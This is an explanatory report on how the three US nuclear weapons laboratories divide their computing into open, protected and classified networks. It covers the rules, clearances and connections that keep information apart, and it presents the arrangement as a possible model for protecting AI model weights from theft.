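# Open, protected and classified networks at the US nuclear weapons laboratories, and their use as a model for isolating AI model weights

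## What the laboratories have to keep apart

Three national laboratories design US nuclear weapons and certify those already in the stockpile. They are Los Alamos in New Mexico, Lawrence Livermore in California, and Sandia, which has its main site in Albuquerque and a smaller one in Livermore. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the part of a warhead that produces the nuclear explosion, and Sandia engineers most of the other parts, such as the arming and firing systems. The government owns the laboratories, but contractors run them for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within the Department of Energy. A partnership called Triad National Security took over Los Alamos in 2018. Nearly everyone who works at the laboratories is therefore employed by a contractor.

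Weapons are only part of the laboratories' work. Since the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, the laboratories have judged the condition of the weapons mostly from simulations and from experiments short of a nuclear explosion. Both depend on how metals, plastics and explosives age and behave under enormous pressure, and much of this is ordinary materials science, which universities also study and journals publish. The laboratories also work for other agencies and for companies, and they recruit university researchers who want to keep publishing. One page of Sandia News' *Information & Security Engineering* reports both a new computing cluster that will support climate modelling and a classified cloud service that Sandia is building for the whole weapons complex.

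Each laboratory runs several computer networks and gives them its own names. The networks fall into three tiers (open, protected and classified), according to the most sensitive information each may hold.

People concerned with AI security have begun to consider this arrangement as a way to protect model weights. Weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other machines with a modest amount of code, out of the developer's sight and without the limits the developer puts on its own service. The developer cannot recall or disable a stolen copy, and the thief can duplicate it at will. A company can make a stolen password useless by changing it, but it has no such remedy for a stolen model, just as a government has none for the stolen design of a weapon it has already built.

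The laboratories need several networks because even one scientist's files can require different levels of protection. For example, a materials scientist who studies how metals deform under shock might have a paper on tantalum that she has published in a journal, an unclassified simulation code that she cannot send abroad without a government licence, and the results of using that code to model a component inside a warhead.

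### Restricted Data and other classified information

The warhead calculation is Restricted Data, the legal category that Congress created for nuclear weapons information. The definition, reproduced in the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, covers all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes information that the government has declassified or formally removed from the category.

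Most government secrets become classified only when an official decides that disclosure would do harm. Weapons design information, by contrast, is Restricted Data because of its subject, which is why lawyers sometimes call it "born secret". The scientist's output has that status as soon as the computer writes it to disk, before anybody has looked at it or marked it.

In a rule on nuclear classification, the Department of Energy (2018) traced its authority over Restricted Data to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and described that authority as government-wide, so other agencies that hold weapons information follow the department's rules for it. Information can also leave the category. The Act (govinfo) required the department's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, to review Restricted Data continuously to find what it could release without undue risk to the common defence.

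Three other kinds of classified information sit beside it.

- Formerly Restricted Data is, despite the name, still classified. The Department of Energy's *Formerly Restricted Data* describes it as information that the Energy and Defense departments have jointly judged to concern mainly the military use of atomic weapons. The number of weapons in a particular part of the stockpile would be an example.
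- Transclassified foreign nuclear information concerns the nuclear programmes of other countries. The government has moved it out of Restricted Data so that intelligence agencies can handle it more easily.
- National Security Information is everything else that the government classifies, from diplomatic cables to war plans. Its basis is a presidential order, not a statute.

All of these categories have levels. For Restricted Data and National Security Information, the levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, in increasing order of the damage disclosure would do. Part 1045 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out the working rules for the nuclear categories and how a member of the public can challenge the department's classification of National Security Information.

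### Sensitive unclassified information

The scientist's code belongs to a large and varied category of unclassified information whose release is limited by law or policy. Export control is the simplest case. The government requires a licence before anyone sends certain technology abroad, and a simulation code with military uses can fall under that requirement. An export need not cross a border. If a foreign colleague in the next office opens the source code, the law generally treats that as an export to the colleague's country. A shared folder on an open network without access controls could therefore put the laboratory in breach even if nobody sent a file anywhere.

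Unclassified controlled nuclear information (UCNI) is narrower. It covers such matters as the design of plants that produce nuclear material and the security measures that protect them. The regulation in the Department of Energy's *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* (2008) prohibits its unauthorised release. The department said it amended the regulation partly to stop staff from applying the controls too broadly. Reviewing officials, who decide what counts as UCNI, need some training and must pass a practical examination. Their written appointments cover only named subjects, and they must take another test after three years to keep the authority.

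The department long used its own label, "Official Use Only", for the rest. Other agencies had dozens of similar labels, and in 2010 President Obama ordered a single system, Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI), to replace them. UCOR, which cleans up old nuclear sites at Oak Ridge for the department, defines CUI for its staff as unclassified information that laws, regulations or government-wide policies require people to safeguard. The new system includes export-controlled information and UCNI.

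The change has been slow. *DOE O 471.7, Controlled Unclassified Information* (Hamilton, 2022) set up the department's programme and cancelled the Official Use Only order a little over eleven years after the president's instruction. At Sandia the old categories did not "map neatly" onto the new ones, according to Sandia News. The laboratory appointed liaison staff to answer questions and built a point-and-click tool that produces the right markings. UCOR set its changeover for 1 September 2026. Documents with old labels will therefore sit alongside documents with new ones on the protected networks for years, and software that finds sensitive files by their markings has to recognise both.

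### Public information

The scientist's paper does not need to be kept secret, and the Department of Energy wants people to read it. The department's *Scientific and Technical Information Management* (2026) requires that the results of research the department pays for reach the public promptly, within legal, security and privacy limits. An earlier order, the department's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2007), restates a national policy from the Reagan administration that the government may not restrict the conduct or reporting of federally funded fundamental research unless it has classified the research or a law already restricts it.

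The laboratories have a duty of openness, so they cannot keep everything on classified computers, even though those are secure enough for all their work. If a scientist kept a paper on tantalum there, her university co-author could not log in to work on it, and the file would need a review before release because classified information may have got into it unnoticed. A single open network would make the paper easy to share but would expose her warhead calculations. Neither network would suit her code, which American colleagues at other institutions may need but some of her foreign visitors are not allowed to see.

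### Clearances and need to know

A person needs a clearance to read classified information. The government grants one if it judges, after a background investigation, that it can trust the person with secrets. The Energy Department has two kinds, Q and L, which correspond roughly to other agencies' Top Secret and Secret clearances, except in the access they give to Restricted Data. A Q clearance makes its holder eligible for every level of classified information, including Secret and Top Secret Restricted Data. An L clearance covers Restricted Data only up to Confidential, but other information up to Secret. The scientist's calculation is very likely Secret Restricted Data, so she needs a Q clearance to run it. A technician with an L clearance would be ineligible to see it, but could read a Secret report on some other national security matter.

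A clearance makes a person eligible to see classified information but does not by itself give access to any of it. The person must also have a need to know, meaning that their work requires the particular information. Whoever holds the information usually decides this, and has to ask what the other person wants it for. A chemist with a Q clearance who works on explosives down the corridor may not see the warhead calculation out of curiosity, although the government trusts him with equally serious secrets. The rule is harder to enforce by computer than to state, and the laboratories use further divisions inside the classified tier to enforce it.

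Sensitive unclassified information requires no clearance, but access to it is still restricted. People may read UCNI only if they need it for official duties. Access to the export-controlled code depends mostly on nationality and immigration status, or on a licence, so two people with the same clearance, or with none, can have different rights to it.

### The orders in force

Two Energy Department orders set most of the rules. One is the cybersecurity order, DOE O 205.1D, which the department approved on 30 April 2024 to replace a 2022 version (Department of Energy, 2024). It requires every system, including the open networks and any outside cloud service, to have an authorisation to operate. Following a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the laboratory first categorises the system by the information it will handle and the harm that a loss would cause. The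 laboratory then chooses matching safeguards and puts them in place, and assessors test them before an authorising official decides whether the system may run.

That first step ties a network to a stated level of information. Approval covers only the system and the kinds of information described, and a significant change in security requirements requires a new approval decision. Classified systems count as national security systems and follow stricter rules from the interagency Committee on National Security Systems. The scientist's three files therefore need machines with three different approvals. If she moved the warhead calculation to the computer that holds her code, she would break the rules however well that computer is defended, because nobody has approved it for Restricted Data.

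The authorising official must be a federal employee, with a clearance where the work requires one, so no contractor can approve its own network. The official accepts the remaining risk in writing and may attach conditions. The official may extend an expiring approval by at most a year, and only for listed reasons such as moving to a new system. Connecting one system to another requires a written agreement, which the parties must review periodically.

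One clause of the order requires the department's systems to move towards an arrangement in which each application has its own perimeter and its defenders treat it as though it faced the internet. Under this approach, a user's presence on an inner network proves nothing about the user. This fits a little awkwardly with a design built on tiers, but the two are compatible because a tier can limit what a network holds while each application still checks everyone who tries to use it. A laboratory that relied on tiers alone would not meet the order's requirements.

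NNSA also has its own directive, *SD 205.1, Baseline Cybersecurity Program*, but it supplements Order 205.1B, which is two revisions behind the current Order 205.1D. NNSA drafted a replacement after an outside body, the Institute for Defense Analysis, reviewed the agency's compliance with federal cybersecurity requirements. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA plans to finalize new cybersecurity directive in April, agency tells GAO* reports that NNSA told the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that it planned to issue a final version. It is uncertain whether the replacement took effect. Either way, Order 205.1D makes the NNSA administrator responsible for keeping a baseline programme.

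The other main order, the Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), DOE O 470.7, dates from 5 August 2026. It replaced eight earlier orders, including 471.6 on classified matter and 471.7 on CUI. For most subjects it refers the laboratories to regulations and other orders, so the rules are now spread out as follows.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Authorising computer systems | DOE O 205.1D |
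| Security plans and physical protection | DOE O 470.7 |
| Eligibility for clearances | DOE O 472.2A; 10 CFR 710 |
| Identifying classified information | DOE O 475.2B; 10 CFR 1045 |
| Extra controls on nuclear weapon data | DOE O 452.8 |
| UCNI | 10 CFR 1017 |
| CUI | 32 CFR 2002 |
| Foreign nationals' access to unclassified work | DOE O 142.3C |
| Insider threats | DOE O 470.5A |

An order binds a contractor through its contract, so a cancelled order remains binding until the contract changes. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9* records one such change. A modification effective 18 August 2026 added Order 470.7, removed 471.7 and kept 205.1D. This list is good evidence of which orders are current, but Fermilab is a physics laboratory with no weapons mission, and the weapons laboratories' contracts may contain different orders on a given day. A document from Livermore or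 Los Alamos that still cites 471.6 may therefore be correct.

The department presents Order 470.7 as a move from uniform requirements to decisions based on each site's risks, so how a laboratory keeps information apart is likely to depend more on local decisions. Each contractor writes a security plan for its site, including its procedures for classified matter, and a federal official approves it. The approved plan has the force of a departmental order, and the government can fine a contractor that violates its provisions on classified information. Laboratories do not usually publish these plans, so an outsider has to piece the arrangement together from what each laboratory tells its own users.

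## The zones at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia

Each laboratory runs its own named networks within the three tiers, and these networks are its zones. To compare zones, it is enough to know what each may hold, who may use it, and what it may connect to. These rules constrain each other. For example, if a laboratory lets foreign collaborators log in to a network from the internet, it has to keep some files off that network and limit which other networks a user can reach from it.

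The zones' names can be misleading. Livermore and Sandia each have an unclassified zone with "restricted" in its name, but neither zone may hold Restricted Data. Livermore's "open" computing facility is open only in the sense that it is unclassified, and every user needs an account.

### Los Alamos

Los Alamos names its networks after colours. In *High-Performance Computing at Los Alamos*, Mohd-Yusof (2011) described three of them, Red, Yellow and Turquoise, to a workshop of geoscientists.

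Red is the classified network. The slides describe it as physically disconnected from any other network. It is cut off from the internet and the laboratory's unclassified networks, but it is connected to classified networks elsewhere, so people at the other weapons laboratories can use it if they have a clearance and an account. According to instructions that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gave its users in October 2025, someone at a classified Livermore machine can log in to Tycho or Crossroads, two classified machines at Los Alamos. The user does not type another password, because Los Alamos accepts a temporary credential from the Livermore login. The traffic travels over encrypted links between the sites.

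Yellow is the default network for unclassified computers, including ordinary office machines. A firewall protects it from the internet, and anyone connecting from outside has to pass a stronger identity check than a password alone. In 2011, foreign nationals could use Yellow, including remotely, with the laboratory's approval. GAO's *Information Security*, a 2008 audit for Congress, counted 688 foreign nationals with access to the laboratory's unclassified network, and noted that two Energy Department offices had already criticised the policies on that access. Yellow may hold export-controlled code, so access to the network cannot by itself entitle a person to read everything there, and the laboratory also needs controls on individual files and folders.

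Turquoise is for work with outside partners. In 2011 a collaborator could log in from the internet through a single gateway machine without a virtual private network (VPN), which connects a distant computer to an internal network over an encrypted channel. But nobody could put export-controlled source code or data on Turquoise, and its users had no access to the laboratory's long-term archive. Turquoise also had separate file systems, so a file saved on Yellow did not appear on Turquoise unless somebody copied it there.

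The ban on export-controlled code must have been inconvenient, because Turquoise had most of the unclassified computing power. Mohd-Yusof's list of production machines gives speeds for six unclassified clusters, and the four on Turquoise provide about 95 per cent of their combined speed. A scientist whose code was banned from Turquoise had to use the small clusters on Yellow or, with a clearance, the much larger classified machines.

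Los Alamos has since changed this arrangement. It keeps its current user documentation behind a login, so the best public evidence is Livermore's instructions to its own staff for connecting to Los Alamos. In November 2023 Livermore described Turquoise as the "collaborative" network and listed a cluster called Rocinante on it. Livermore users reached Trinitite, a machine on Yellow, through a special gateway. By October 2025 Turquoise had two parts. The Collaborative Enclave, with a cluster called Chicoma, still admits users from any location through the old gateway. The Restricted Enclave now contains Rocinante, and users of Livermore's own restricted zone log in to it directly. Los Alamos has retired the special gateway to Trinitite.

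The instructions cover how to reach the Restricted Enclave but not what it may hold. It probably belongs to the protected tier, since Livermore users must start their connection from a zone that handles sensitive files. If so, the 2011 rule against export-controlled code now applies only to the collaborative half of Turquoise, and anyone told that a file is "on Turquoise" needs to ask which half.

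The basic contrast between open and closed networks has not changed. Martinez, Connor and colleagues (2020), in *HPC Infrastructure Security*, told students that the open collaborative network was reachable from the internet "but still locked down", while the restricted networks were a "dark site" with no internet access. None of these descriptions mentions a green network at Los Alamos, though Livermore has one.

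### Livermore

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's supercomputing centre runs an unclassified Open Computing Facility and a classified Secure Computing Facility. The open facility contains a Collaboration Zone, a Restricted Zone, and an Infrastructure Zone for equipment the other two share, such as storage. The laboratory publishes a list of what each zone may hold, which is more precise than anything Los Alamos or Sandia makes public.

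- The Collaboration Zone may hold export-controlled information and most CUI. It may not hold UCNI or naval nuclear propulsion information, which concerns the reactors in submarines and aircraft carriers.
- The Restricted Zone may hold all of these, including UCNI and naval propulsion information, but nothing classified.
- The Secure Computing Facility may hold information up to Secret Restricted Data. That includes two "Sigma" categories of weapon data, which carry extra limits on who may see them. A Top Secret file has to go somewhere else.

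The Collaboration Zone is hard to place in the three tiers. It may hold sensitive information, like a protected network, but Livermore admits foreign nationals and lets people log in from the internet, as on an open network. Livermore's rule is looser than the one on the 2011 Los Alamos slides, which barred export-controlled files from the collaborators' network. At Livermore, an export-controlled code can be on the same machine as a foreign user who is not allowed to see it, with only file permissions preventing access.

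Livermore's pages are also slightly inconsistent. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Accessing the Collaboration and Restricted Zones*, a guide to permitted connections, labels the Collaboration Zone's home directories, shared workspaces and archive "No sensitive content". "Sensitive" here may mean only the kinds of information that have to stay in the Restricted Zone. A cautious scientist would still keep export-controlled work in the Restricted Zone.

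Livermore's unclassified supercomputers used to be on the laboratory's Enterprise Network, the "yellow" network that also served staff desktops. The laboratory then planned an open campus for work with outside partners, and wanted to admit users from countries that the Energy Department treats as sensitive. It therefore announced that it would take the supercomputers off the Enterprise Network and divide them into zones. Most went into the Collaboration Zone, and a few smaller ones went into the Restricted Zone for people whose projects needed it.

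After the change, people in the Collaboration Zone no longer needed a VPN to connect from outside, but they lost most access from the supercomputers back to the office network. Staff could no longer open the supercomputers' file systems as folders on their desktops. Restricted Zone users needed special approval and another password device. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Bulletin 468* warned them that their home directories in the Collaboration Zone would be empty after the change, apart from default settings files. The bulletin also postponed entry for users from sensitive countries from 4 October, the date in the first announcement, to 18 October, about seven weeks after the new access rules were due to take effect.

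**What may connect to what.** Livermore's guide covers dozens of combinations of machines, storage systems and folders. The rules for logging in come down to these:

| Starting point | Collaboration Zone | Restricted Zone | Office network services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | Yes, with a token | Only through a VPN, with a Restricted Zone token | Not listed |
| Livermore desktop | Yes, with a token | Yes, with a Restricted Zone token | Yes |
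| Collaboration Zone machine | Yes | No | No |
| Restricted Zone machine | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A token is a device or program that generates a one-time code. Livermore requires the code for logins from the internet, so a thief who copied a stored key from someone's laptop could not log in from there with the key alone.

Users can log in from the Restricted Zone to the Collaboration Zone, but not in the other direction. Someone who stole a collaborator's account could use the machines in the Collaboration Zone but could not log in from there to the Restricted Zone or the office network. A stolen Restricted Zone account would be worse because it would give access to all three networks.

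Files are less strictly separated than logins. Each zone has its own home directories, but the two share a software folder. Restricted Zone users can add and change files in it, while Collaboration Zone users can only read and run them. This protects the Restricted Zone from programs that outsiders have tampered with, but a careless Restricted Zone user could still save a sensitive program where every collaborator can read it. One login machine in the Restricted Zone also has access to the Collaboration Zone's large file system, "for convenience" according to the guide. Users are therefore largely responsible for judging what may move between the two unclassified zones, whereas a file leaving the classified facility needs a reviewer's approval.

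Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has two classified networks, the Secure Computing Facility and iSNSI (SNSI stands for Secret National Security Information). The Secure Computing Facility is physically isolated from the open facility. Staff whose offices have no connection to it can use shared offices in Building 453, according to the laboratory's *Access Prerequisites*. iSNSI has a cluster called Pinot, and the laboratory describes the network as a separate destination for files, with its own servers and accounts.

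Livermore does not publish its reasons for keeping this material on a separate network, but a likely one is that people with L clearances may not see Secret Restricted Data. Livermore could give them accounts on iSNSI and not on the Secure Computing Facility. A Livermore request form rules out transfers from SNSI to the Secure Computing Facility, and only approved SNSI users may send unclassified files into SNSI.

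**The green network.** Outside the supercomputing zones, Livermore has an unrestricted "green" network for visitors. *Computer Access*, the laboratory's guide for users of its laser facility, lists this network beside the restricted yellow one and a "blue" one for foreign nationals. The laboratory has also used the green network to share research data, and described a 700-terabyte store there, the Green Data Oasis, meant for scientific data that outside collaborators needed. The supercomputing centre also lists a Green Collaboration Environment as a way to work with outsiders.

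### Sandia

Sandia's main networks are the Sandia Open Network, the Sandia Restricted Network and the Sandia Classified Network. *Network Operations at Sandia National Laboratories* (Rarick, 2007), a talk for Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, gives the number of machines on each.

| Network | Machines, November 2007 |
|---|---|
| Open | More than 2,900 |
| Restricted | More than 26,000 |
| Classified | More than 3,800 |
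| Standalone classified machines | More than 1,100 |

These counts are nearly twenty years old and are a poor guide to Sandia's size today, but they show where people worked. About three machines in four were on the Restricted Network, and fewer than one in ten were on the Open Network. Most employees of a weapons laboratory spent most of their time on unclassified but protected computers. More than a fifth of the classified machines were not connected to any network. To use a file on one of them, a person had to go to that machine or carry the file from it.

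The Restricted Network is the ordinary working environment. Sandia National Laboratories describes it to visitors as a monitored network from which users can reach both the internet and the laboratory's internal services. Sandia staff may work on CUI there, since *SEC150* (2023), a Sandia security briefing, allows CUI only on approved systems and the laboratory's marking tool runs on the Restricted Network. Staff can log in from home through a gateway with a password and a security key. The Open Network carries material that outsiders need to see, such as the travel office's external web pages.

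The Classified Network is for classified work on a need-to-know basis, and users need a Q clearance to request an account. Sandia National Laboratories' *SNL Internal Webpages* lists off-site access to it as "Not Available". That rule applies to staff working away from the site, but employees of Los Alamos and Livermore can apply for accounts and connect through the classified links between the laboratories. According to Sandia News, the classified cloud that Sandia is building will provide email and collaboration tools to everyone connected to the classified network.

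Guests who bring their own computers to Sandia use the Sandia Hotel Network, which provides internet access but no access to internal systems. Sandia's visitor centre has six terminals for the Restricted Network, which requires the right credentials, and six for the Hotel Network, where visitors without those credentials can still read email.

Giving an outside researcher access to some of a laboratory's files but not the rest is much harder than giving a guest only internet access. Sandia studied this problem at length, and *Sandia Extended Network* (Gomez and Gossage, 2002) sets out the requirements for a solution.

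Sandia was then giving outsiders access to parts of the Restricted Network, and the study listed problems with the method. Staff arranged each connection by hand and kept no proper record of who had connected or why. The network's filters could recognise a computer's address but not the person using it. Most seriously, an outsider with permission to use one server might be able to log in from it to other machines. The method worked, with difficulty, for a few hundred people, but Sandia wanted a network that would normally serve about 500 and could grow to 5,000.

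Sandia's architects scored three options for outsiders: leaving them on the Restricted Network, moving them to the Open Network, or building a separate limited-access area between the two. All four scorers preferred the separate area, which averaged 3.52, against 2.32 for the existing arrangement and 2.15 for the Open Network. Because the group was small and included Gossage himself, the scores are better evidence of the designers' reasoning than of what would work best. The Open Network's obvious drawback was that outside partners often needed sensitive information that did not belong there.

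According to the study, Sandia could never grant a limited-access user general access as an exception, because even one exception would return the laboratory to its original situation. The designers assumed that outsiders working on site would break the rules only by accident. They conceded that guarding against a determined insider would require much stricter control of the buildings and wiring.

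By 2011 Sandia had an External Collaborative Network that did a similar job, though it is unclear whether it came out of this study. Haskell (2011), in *ASC PSAAP Alliances Computing at Sandia National Laboratories*, described the computers open to university researchers with NNSA funding. They could apply to use Glory, a cluster on the Restricted Network that reserved a tenth of its time for them. Approved foreign nationals could use Ebird, a part of an older cluster that Sandia had moved to the collaborative network. Ebird had about a seventh of Glory's peak speed. The network still exists, now called the External Collaboration Network, and its login page warns users that they have no privacy on it (Sandia National Laboratories, *External Collaboration Network*).

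Two sets of slides, written a month apart, use the name "Secure Restricted Network", or SRN, for different networks. In Mohd-Yusof's earlier slides, it means Red, the classified network at Los Alamos. In Haskell's, it means Sandia's Restricted Network, which was unclassified and had a connection to the internet. Staff at the two laboratories worked together and could hold accounts at both. If a Los Alamos scientist had told a Sandia colleague to put a weapons calculation "on the SRN", meaning Red, the colleague could have put it on the unclassified network.

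### The zones compared

The table uses the most recent description available for each zone. For some zones the laboratories publish only part of the answer.

| Zone | Tier | May hold | Who may use it | Main connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos Red | Classified | Classified information | Cleared users, including some from the other weapons laboratories | Other laboratories' classified machines; no unclassified network |
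| Los Alamos Yellow | Protected | Sensitive unclassified information, including export-controlled code | Staff and approved foreign nationals | Internet, through a firewall |
| Los Alamos Turquoise, Collaborative Enclave | Open | Unclassified work; no export-controlled files under the 2011 rule | Staff and outside collaborators | Internet, through a gateway |
| Los Alamos Turquoise, Restricted Enclave | Probably protected | Not published | Los Alamos users and account holders from Livermore's Restricted Zone | Direct login from Livermore's Restricted Zone |
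| Livermore green network | Open | Data for sharing with outsiders | Visitors and collaborators | Outside the supercomputing zones |
| Livermore Collaboration Zone | Protected by contents, open by access | Most CUI and export-controlled files; no UCNI or naval propulsion information | Staff and collaborators, including foreign nationals | Internet; no login to the Restricted Zone |
| Livermore Restricted Zone | Protected | All sensitive unclassified information | People with a project need and special approval | VPN or other laboratories; may log in to the Collaboration Zone |
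| Livermore Secure Computing Facility | Classified | Up to Secret Restricted Data | Cleared account holders | Other laboratories' classified machines |
| Livermore iSNSI | Classified | Secret National Security Information | Approved SNSI users | No transfers to the Secure Computing Facility |
| Sandia Open Network | Open | Material for outsiders | Public-facing services | Internet |
| Sandia Restricted Network | Protected | CUI | Staff and approved outsiders | Internet; remote login through a gateway |
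| Sandia Classified Network | Classified | Classified information | Q-cleared users with a need to know | Other laboratories' classified machines; no login from home |
| Sandia Hotel Network | Open | Guests' own traffic | Guests with their own computers | Internet only |
| Sandia External Collaboration Network | Not published | Not published | Approved collaborators, including foreign nationals | Login page on the internet |

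The classified zones at the three laboratories are very similar, but the unclassified ones vary a good deal. For example, export-controlled code is allowed on Livermore's Collaboration Zone but was banned from Los Alamos's Turquoise network, although both exist for outside collaborators.

The unclassified zones are also becoming more closely linked. *Remote Computing Enablement*, a poster by Heer, Santos and colleagues from all three laboratories, describes a project that began in 2019 to make remote supercomputing as easy as local use. The poster shows the Los Alamos Restricted Enclave, Livermore's Restricted Zone and a Sandia zone of the same name on an unclassified network that the three laboratories share. The project removed gateways that made users prove their identity several times, and a login credential from one laboratory now works on another's machines. Each laboratory still decides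 who has an account. But the changes might make it easier for an attacker who took over a user's session in one protected zone to reach that user's accounts in the other two.

### A foreign co-author and an export-controlled code

Suppose the materials scientist's co-author is a Japanese citizen at a university in Kyoto. He has measured how fast the back of a tantalum plate moves after an impact and wants to plot predictions from her export-controlled code beside his data.

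She cannot simply give him an account on the machine that holds the code and let him open it. Under the definition Los Alamos National Laboratory gives its staff, that would be an export even if he were visiting New Mexico at the time.

A researcher who has a simulation code can run it for one who does not. For example, the second researcher might send the thickness of a plate and the speed of an impact, and get back the predicted velocities without ever holding the code. An AI developer does much the same when it sells answers from a model and keeps the weights on its own machines.

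She still has to check the results before she sends them, because her code's output may or may not fall under the same controls as the code. A velocity curve for one plate is probably publishable. A full table of the constants that describe tantalum at extreme pressure might be controlled technology, since a foreign weapons programme could put the constants into its own code. She cannot rely on the network to settle this. Livermore tells users of its file transfer service that authors remain responsible for getting their data reviewed before it leaves the laboratory.

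Where she does the work depends on her employer.

- At Los Alamos she would run the code on Yellow, or probably on the Restricted Enclave. Once the results had passed review, she could copy them to the Collaborative Enclave, where her co-author could have an account.
- At Livermore the rules appear to let her run the code in the Collaboration Zone, where he could also have an account. A wrong setting on one folder would then expose the source code to him. It would be safer to run it in the Restricted Zone and copy out only the results. She would also have to keep the program itself out of the shared software folder.
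- At Sandia she would run it on the Restricted Network and could share the results through the External Collaboration Network.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Uncleared Foreign Nationals* requires an approved security plan before a foreign national can access any unclassified information or computer system that is not open to the public. A US citizen on Sandia's staff must submit the request 5 to 60 days in advance, depending mainly on the foreign national's citizenship and the access they need. The foreign national may also have to supply a curriculum vitae covering the past ten years without gaps.

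If the results are fit to publish, a laboratory scientist may be able to work with a foreign collaborator without most of the usual access requirements. Los Alamos National Laboratory waives approval for a foreign national who works on one of its projects entirely off site, provided the results are open, non-sensitive and publishable. Sandia has a similar exemption with more conditions, including that the person uses no Sandia network except the Hotel Network. The scientist could then email the results to the collaborator, who would not need an account in any zone.

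Access may depend on citizenship. A job advertisement for Los Alamos National Laboratory says that citizens of Russia, Iran and North Korea, among others, may not enter the weapons laboratories' facilities unless they are permanent residents of the United States. An advertisement is a weak source for a legal rule, and this one covers entry to the facilities, not the receipt of published results.

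The arrangement no longer works if the co-author wants to change the physics in the code, because he would have to read it. She would then need an export licence covering him, or they would have to switch to a code without export controls, which both could run on Turquoise.

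## What makes two networks separate

Los Alamos has described Red as physically disconnected from any other network, yet cleared users at Livermore can log in to it. Both can be true because people use "separation" for four arrangements: a firewall with a strong login, separate machines and storage on one site, an encrypted link over outside lines, and an air gap.

### Firewalls and separate machines

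A firewall leaves two networks physically connected but passes only the traffic its rules allow. Combined with a strong login, as on Los Alamos's Yellow network, it keeps out attackers who scan for unprotected machines and those who have only a stolen password. It does much less against someone who takes over a laptop while its owner is logged in, because that traffic looks legitimate. Staff also need email and the web, so the rules have to allow both, and a malicious attachment can get through. A mistake in the rules or a flaw in the firewall's software can expose every machine behind it.

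Giving each network its own machines and storage removes the path between them. *High Performance Computing at Sandia National Labs* (Cahoon, Noe and Vandevender, 1995) describes a laboratory that ran separate Cray supercomputers and tape stores for classified and unclassified work. Someone who broke into the unclassified Cray could not open a classified file from there, however skilled they were, because no machine they could reach held one. The main remaining risk is that someone with access to both sides copies a file onto a disk and carries it across.

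Sandia used some of its supercomputers for both classified and unclassified work. Its largest machine in 1995, an Intel Paragon with 3,744 processors, switched between the two on a schedule. A later supercomputer, Red Storm, had connections to both networks. *Sandia HPC Network Infrastructure* (Naegle, 2008) proposed also letting several isolated programmes, some of them Top Secret, take turns on Red Storm, each with its own storage cluster and time slots. Sharing a machine saves a great deal of money, but the separation then depends on staff clearing the processors' memory and changing the connections correctly at every switch.

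### How an encrypted link works

The laboratories connected their classified machines over long distances mainly because supercomputers were expensive. In *Energy links supercomputers* (Jackson, 2000), a Sandia engineer says it made no economic sense for each laboratory to own the fastest machine: "Rather than spend money replicating them, we want to build communications." The Department of Energy planned only one machine at each new level of speed, none of them at Sandia, so Sandia's weapons engineers had to use computers in other cities.

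Suppose that the materials scientist works at Los Alamos and sends the results of her warhead calculation to a classified machine at Livermore.

1. The file crosses Los Alamos's classified cabling in readable form until it reaches an encryptor, a box with one side on the classified network and the other on the outside line.
2. The encryptor scrambles each packet of data with a secret key that it shares with the encryptor at Livermore, and addresses the result to that encryptor.
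3. A telephone company's equipment carries the scrambled packets across the country as it would any other customer's traffic.
4. The Livermore encryptor unscrambles the packets and passes them to Livermore's classified network. It discards any packet that did not come from a device with the right key.

Most nuclear weapons data needs "Type 1" encryption, which the National Security Agency (NSA) approves for classified information. *Energy works on high-end supercomputer WANs* (Daukantas, 2000) describes two designs the laboratories could choose from. Point-to-point encryption scrambles everything on the line as one continuous stream, including the addresses. Equipment along the way therefore cannot route the data, so each pair of sites needs its own line, and four sites would need six lines. End-to-end encryption scrambles the contents but leaves the delivery information readable, so all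 the sites can share one network. Sandia's Dona Crawford said the older point-to-point method could not scale to the network the laboratories were planning.

A good encryptor stops the telephone company, or anyone who taps its cables, from reading the file or inserting a false one. An eavesdropper can still see when the sites exchange data and roughly how much, and anyone who cuts the cable can stop the traffic. Encryption also does not protect the file from an intruder already on the classified network at either end, where the file is readable.

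### The networks between the sites

In 1995 the Energy Department was finishing its approval of SecureNet, which let participating sites share classified data and computers. Engineers built it by attaching Motorola encryption units to ESnet, the department's network for scientific research. Weapons data would therefore travel on the same network as open science, with only encryption separating the two.

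**The computing programme's network.** SecureNet was too slow for the output of weapons simulations, so the department's computing programme leased faster lines between Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia's two sites. The lines ran at 2.5 gigabits a second from 2001. In 2006 the programme replaced them with a ring of 10-gigabit lines from the telephone company Qwest, which Naegle said gave four times the capacity for half the cost. His map shows stops in Denver, Salt Lake City, El Paso and Los Angeles, among other cities. If one side of the ring failed, traffic could go round the other way.

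Each site had four encryptors, each handling one gigabit a second. Together they could fill less than half of a 10-gigabit line, which made them the bottleneck. Typical transfers ran at 200 megabytes a second, so a terabyte took about 83 minutes.

The Enterprise Secure Network (ESN) carries Secret Restricted Data for the whole weapons complex, including the factories, whereas the computing network joined four sites that ran supercomputers. In *The NNSA Enterprise Secure Network*, Brown (2011) counted about 20 sites on the ESN, among them NNSA headquarters, the Pantex plant in Texas, which assembles warheads, and a White House office. Each site runs its own installation of the same standard equipment. A central system manages identities, and a central team watches for intrusions. Offices too small to justify a full installation connect to a shared hub through an encryptor.

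NNSA also runs a National Security Network for Secret information that is not Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* describes this network as connected to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's Secret-level network. An NNSA technology manager says in GovCIO Media & Research's *Agencies Push Aggressive Multi-Cloud Efforts Across Government* (2026) that the agency operates six classified networks in total.

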